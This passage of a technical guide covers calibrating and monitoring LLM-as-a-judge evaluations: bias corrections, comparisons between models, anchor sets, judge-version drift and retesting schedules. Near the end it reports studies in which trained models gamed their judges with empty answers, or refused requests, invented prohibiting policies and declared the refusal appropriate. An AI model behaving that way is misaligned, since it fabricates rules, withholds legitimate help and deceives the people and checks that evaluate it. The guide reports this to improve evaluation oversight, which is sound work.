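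| Rogan–Gladen, labels for both models | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as for Qwen only | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

With labels for Qwen only, the correction turned a wrong result into a much larger wrong result, and the interval gave no hint of a problem. When two models share one calibration set, $F$ cancels and the corrected difference is

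$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

As long as J is positive, this correction can't change which model is ahead. It only multiplies the raw difference, by about 2.6 with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.9 with Gemma 4.

The raw difference was wrong because the judges treated the two models differently. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and the interval for the difference between them was far from zero. (Some of these rejections may have been fair, because a model can choose the right letter after incomplete reasoning.)

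Calibrating on each model separately removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead, and three of its four intervals lay entirely above the true value. With such weak judges, PPI++ depends mainly on the labelled questions, which probably favoured Gemma by chance. Both judges used the same labelled questions, so their similar results aren't independent evidence.

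Fiedler proposes checking J for each model, and the difference in J between them, before trusting a shared correction. These checks would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, with Gemma 4 as the judge, J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 points behind (interval 1.0 to 10.6), when it was 0.3 points ahead.

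A judge can be stricter with one model without much difference in J. Gemma 4 accepted about 4 points fewer of Gemma 3's correct responses than of Qwen's, and about 1 point fewer of its flawed ones. These differences partly cancel in J, but both lower Gemma 3's score. They account for about 5 points of the 6-point error, according to the error formula above. A tester should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

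A raw comparison can also be accurate by luck. In law, Mistral Large accepted about 72% of Gemma's responses and 70% of Qwen's, though only 33% and 31% were correct. The two large errors cancelled, so the raw difference between Gemma and Qwen was almost exactly right.

### Using many judges and many models

Jain and colleagues extend the correction to their 14 models, each of which judged programming feedback written by all 14. If a share $g_i$ of model $i$'s feedback is valid, judge $j$ should accept a share

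$$P_{ij} = g_i S_j + (1-g_i)F_j$$

This gives 196 observed acceptance rates and only 42 unknowns: each model's valid share and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. A regression finds the values that best fit the observed rates.

Without human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 percentage points, worse than that of a simple vote. The acceptance rates alone can't show whether the feedback is good or the judges are lenient. Jain and colleagues therefore penalize estimates that depart from the known rates for models with expert-labelled feedback. With one labelled model, the regression did about as well as their best voting rule, and with five, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

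That is less impressive than it sounds, because the six models were so similar. Five of them had valid shares between 92.8% and 95.4%, and guessing each model's share as the average of the other five would give an average error of about 2.3 points. The five labelled sets also contain roughly 5,000 expert labels.

The regression assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model, which was false for both judges in Fiedler's biology test. A new model whose responses are unusually hard to judge could get a badly wrong estimate.

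### What to report

Researchers disagree about whether to report the corrected or uncorrected score first. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of their task, gives the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected rate as a check. Fiedler found errors in the uncorrected scores in every subject and argues against treating them as unbiased. If the labeled responses are a random sample of those evaluated, the corrected score is the better main result. If they come from somewhere else, it makes sense to report both scores and explain why the judge's error rates should also apply to the evaluated responses.

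Fiedler's checklist covers most of what a reader needs, with a few additions for failure modes:

- the quantity being estimated, the raw acceptance rate and the name of any correction
- how many labels there are, where they came from, and whether different models share them
- sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, separately for each failure mode
- the mix of flaws in the calibration set and in the evaluated responses
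- an interval for the result, and which sources of uncertainty it includes
- for a comparison, how much the judge's error rates differ between the models, with an interval that keeps their answers to the same question together

When J is low or the error rates differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim, not choosing the method with the most favourable result. For the invented judge and the responses with mostly incomplete flaws, a report might read:

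> The judge accepted 77% of 1,000 responses. We estimate that 50% are correct (95% interval 33% to 67%), using a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.39. We weighted the specificity for a mix of 80% incomplete, 10% wrong-step and 10% overconfident responses, and the interval doesn't include uncertainty about that mix. The judge accepts 70% of incomplete responses, so its acceptance of a single response is weak evidence that it is complete.

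## When a working judge must be tested again

A judge's error rates describe how one model, with one prompt, graded one set of responses against one set of labels. If any of these changes, the old rates may no longer apply:

| Event | Rates that tend to move |
|---|---|
| New judge version or prompt | Sensitivity and the false acceptance rate, often in the same direction |
| New model under evaluation | Either rate, for that model's responses |
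| Different tasks | Either rate |
| Different mix of flaws | The pooled false acceptance rate, even if the rate for each flaw stays the same |
| New labelling standard | Mostly the false acceptance rate for the flaw that the standard redefines |
| Training a model on the judge's verdicts | The false acceptance rate for that model's responses, which tends to rise |

A new labelling standard changes the rates even when the judge's verdicts stay the same. In the invented test, the judge accepted 70 of the 100 incomplete responses. If experts later decide that 30 of those 70 are complete enough to count as correct, 70 incomplete responses remain, and the judge accepted 40 of them. Its acceptance rate for incomplete responses falls from 70% to 57%.

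### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a set of labeled responses that the tester runs through the current judge at intervals. The responses and labels never change, so a lasting change in the verdicts can only come from the judge. Verdicts also vary a little from run to run, so it helps to run the original judge several times at the start to measure this variation. The 400 responses from the invented test could serve as anchors, as long as nobody uses the results to rewrite the prompt.

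Suppose the invented judge accepted 70% of 1,000 new responses last month and 78% of another 1,000 this month. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points. The tester reruns the judge on the anchors, which might give either of these results:

| Anchors accepted | Correct | Wrong step | Incomplete | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92 | 8 | 70 | 45 |
| Also higher | 97 | 16 | 83 | 62 |

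If the anchor results are unchanged, the judge hasn't changed but the responses have. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimated share of correct responses of 57% last month and 73% this month. This increase may not be real, because the judge would also accept 78% of responses if the share of correct ones had stayed at 57% while incomplete responses grew from a third of the flawed responses to about three quarters.

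Anchors can't distinguish between these explanations, because they always contain the old mix of flaws. The tester has to label some of the new responses. A random sample of 200 would usually be enough to tell 57% from 73%, and it would also show which flaws the new responses contain.

If the anchor results also rose, the judge has become more lenient. Its sensitivity is now 0.97 and its false acceptance rate 0.54, so the corrected share for this month is about 56%, almost the same as last month. Using the old rates would have shown a false improvement of 16 points. Separation has hardly changed (d′ for incomplete responses was 0.88 and is now 0.93), so a stricter threshold would restore roughly the old behaviour. If the judge has no adjustable score, the tester can go back to the previous version or keep the new one and use the new rates. A random sample is still worth labelling, since the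 judge and the mix of flaws can change in the same month.

### New judge versions

Changing the model version can shift a judge's verdicts a lot. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had frontier models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. The share of papers rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5, on 183 randomly drawn papers, and by 53 points between two Gemini versions, on 60 papers. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't remove the disagreement. With that instruction, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

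The ranking of the papers changed much less. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' estimates of each paper's rank correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for reruns of the same version on another sample. This looks mostly like a change of threshold, but the later version also wrote different reviews. After Guo had the reviews rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. It isn't yet clear which version is more accurate, because the conference's decisions aren't due until December 16, 2026.

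Newer versions aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared neighbouring versions of three open models on research proposals and found a different problem in each:

| Version change | Main effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations | Adjust the scores or threshold |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | Rescore old proposals with the new version |
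| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | Don't use the new version as it is |

The three remedies overlap more in practice than they do in the table. All three version changes reordered proposals more than rerunning the same version did. Adjusting Qwen's scores could correct their average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. Gemma 4 separated sound anchors from flawed ones much better than Gemma 3, so it may well be the better judge even though its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Mistral 3.2 still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores, so the failure came from the combination of version and prompt.

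Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on anchors before any switch. The tester asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half of the new scores share one value, or are sound and flawed anchors less than 0.3 standard deviations apart? If so, don't deploy the new version.
2. Do the two versions agree on the ranking less than two runs of either version do? If so, rescore the old responses or keep the old version.
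3. Do the accept-or-reject verdicts differ on more than 10% of anchors? If so, adjust the scores.

They set these limits after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of commercial models. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, verdicts differed on 12.5% of the anchors, which was enough to require an adjustment under the audit. Verdicts differed on 33% of 220 other proposals, and an adjustment fitted on the anchors reduced this to 19%. The anchors correctly showed that the judge had changed but understated the size of the change, whereas for Gemma they overstated it.

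About 24 anchors were usually enough to diagnose a healthy judge if they included both sound and flawed proposals, but that is far too few to estimate error rates for each failure mode.

### Checking anchors continuously

A provider can change a model without announcing it, so testers may want to check anchors constantly. But every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated the common practice of repeating a significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new observation. On one dataset, this practice raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

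Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. For a judge that accepts or rejects, a simple version is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1 + \lambda_i (x_i - a)\bigr]$$

The value $x_i$ is 1 if the judge accepts the $i$-th randomly drawn anchor and 0 if it rejects it, and $a$ is the original acceptance rate for that kind of anchor. The tester sets the size of each bet, $\lambda_i$, using only earlier results. If the judge is unchanged, each factor averages 1, and the chance that $W$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often the tester checks it.

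For incomplete anchors, $a$ is 0.70. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each acceptance multiplies $W$ by 1.15 and each rejection multiplies it by 0.65. A tester who follows four kinds of anchor in both directions makes eight series of bets, so an overall false-alarm rate of 10% requires an alarm level of 8/0.1 = 80. If the judge now accepts 83% of incomplete anchors, $W$ typically reaches 80 after about 100 of them.

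Li's test tracks the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels for each grading criterion. It could miss a change in a judge that starts accepting more flawed responses and fewer correct ones, because the two shifts cancel in the average. Tracking each kind of anchor separately avoids this.

Li combines the anchors with a monitor of new outputs to decide whether a score fell because the product got worse or because the judge changed. The system attributes the drop to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or within 300 items of the monitor's alarm, and to the product otherwise.

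The first real test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five new items, the system detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, it detected the switch only 7% of the time. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the monitor checks only for falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones.

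A stricter prompt was a harder test because it did lower scores. The system correctly identified a judge change in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on the other. In half of these runs, the product had also become worse. The system reports only the judge change in such cases, so the team has to check the product again after dealing with the judge.

### When the responses change

An unchanged judge can also become less accurate. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, had judges score chatbot conversations from online shopping on a scale from 1 to 5, and abruptly changed the distribution of human scores partway through. One judge's typical error rose from 0.38 points just before the change to 0.67 just after it, with the same model and prompt. Software had tuned that prompt on earlier conversations, and after the change the tuned prompt did slightly worse than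 the original. Retuning reduced the error to 0.48 by the end, still higher than before the change.

Retuning in response to rising error also worked better than retuning on a fixed schedule. With one tuning method, the fixed schedule gave an overall error of 0.53, while retuning whenever the average error over the last 20 conversations reached 0.4 gave 0.47. With another method, the figures were 0.59 and 0.49. This was a small exploratory test, and it assumed that a human score for every conversation arrived immediately, which few companies could arrange. Each retuning also produces a new prompt, so the tester has to measure the error rates again.

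Moving from a test set to real use is a change of responses too, which is why the rejection rules of Fox and colleagues worked poorly on the 261 commercial notes. Here is how often each judge rejected notes with an omission and notes with no known error:

| Judge | Omission, test set | Omission, real notes | No known error, test set | No known error, real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 51.7% | 2.7% | 22.4% |
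| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 85.1% | 6.2% | 44.2% |

Both judges had a higher J on the real notes, so they had not lost their ability to detect omissions, but their thresholds were wrong for the new material. Real notes were less complete than test notes, which lacked one fact by design. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 per test note. The evolved prompt's cut-off of 10 worked when at least 90% of correct test notes scored exactly 10, but only 56% of the real notes with no known error scored 10.

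The evolved prompt also rejected between 30% and 71% of notes with no known error, depending on which of the three products was used, so a hospital that changed its supplier would need to set the threshold again.

Training a model on the judge's verdicts is the hardest change to handle, because training reinforces whatever flaws the judge misses. Gupta and Joshi describe training runs that collapsed after the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with small judges that imitated a larger one. When the small judge didn't reason before scoring, its scores for the trained model kept rising while the larger judge's scores began to fall. The small judge's agreement with the larger one on a fixed test set had not predicted this.

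Models trained with small judges that reasoned also scored well with the larger judge, but partly by deceiving it. They learned to refuse a request, invent a policy that prohibited it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This also deceived GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. A second model judge is therefore not enough of a check during training, and people need to read some of the newest outputs.

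### A weekly sample at Netflix

Netflix tested a combination of regular human labels and a statistical trigger for monitoring its judge, which checks short explanations of why the service recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Each week the team drew about 300 explanations, with fixed shares for those the system had served unchanged, served after revision or dropped. The sample favoured newer titles, where problems were most likely. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict became the label.

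The team then calculated sensitivity, specificity and how often the judge rejected an explanation for the right reason, both for the judge and for each rater. For each measure $M$, the judge had to satisfy

$$M_{\text{judge}} \ge \text{mean}(M_{\text{raters}}) - 2\,\text{sd}(M_{\text{raters}})$$

The judge would be retuned if it fell below the limit on any measure, either in the whole sample or among new titles alone. A person would review the new grading instructions before release, and the team kept the old ones in case it had to go back to them.

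The rule adapts to difficult weeks, because raters disagree more when the explanations are hard to assess. But it can also be too lenient. If three raters had specificities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the judge would pass with 0.65. A team that can't accept a specificity that low should add a fixed minimum. The specificity estimate may also be imprecise in a sample of 300, since flawed explanations were much rarer than good ones.

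The judge stayed within the limits throughout a five-week test, so the trigger never fired and its effect in live use is unknown. The human review still found recurring problems that the measures didn't register, such as comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that shared surface features but came from very different cultural contexts. When a problem recurred, the experts revised the labelling guidelines and retuned the judge to match. Each revision changes the labelling standard, so older labels need checking before anyone compares the new error rates with the old ones.

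### A retesting schedule

For a judge that grades about 1,000 responses a week, a reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every week | Rerun the anchors and compare the acceptance rate of new responses with the baseline |
| Every month | Label a random sample of 100 to 200 new responses |
| Before a new judge version or prompt | Run the old and new judges on all the anchors |
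| New model or type of task | Label its correct and flawed responses and measure the rates separately |
| New labelling standard | Relabel the anchors and recalculate the rates from the stored verdicts |
| During training on the verdicts | Label the newest outputs at regular intervals, including the highest-scoring ones |

The weekly comparison needs a strict limit. If the tests were independent, testing at the 5% level every week would give about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A limit of three standard errors lowers that chance to about 13%. For two samples of 1,000 and an acceptance rate near 70%, three standard errors is about 6 points, so the rise from 70% to 78% would trigger a retest. An alarm from the anchors should also trigger a retest.

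The monthly sample is still necessary when the acceptance rate is steady. If fewer responses are correct but more of the flawed ones are incomplete, the effects of these two changes on the rate can cancel out.

Once the tester has new labels, the choice of remedy depends on the limits already set for each error and on whether the judge's scores still separate correct responses from flawed ones:

| Result of the retest | Remedy |
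|---|---|
| The current threshold still meets the limits | Re-estimate the error rates and use them to correct reported scores |
| Only a different threshold would meet them | Move the threshold and confirm it on fresh responses |
| No threshold would meet them | Return to the previous version if it still works, or rebuild the judge |

If the judge changed partway through a comparison between models, new error rates can correct the averages but not the individual verdicts. It is safer to run one version on all the responses, including those the old version already graded.
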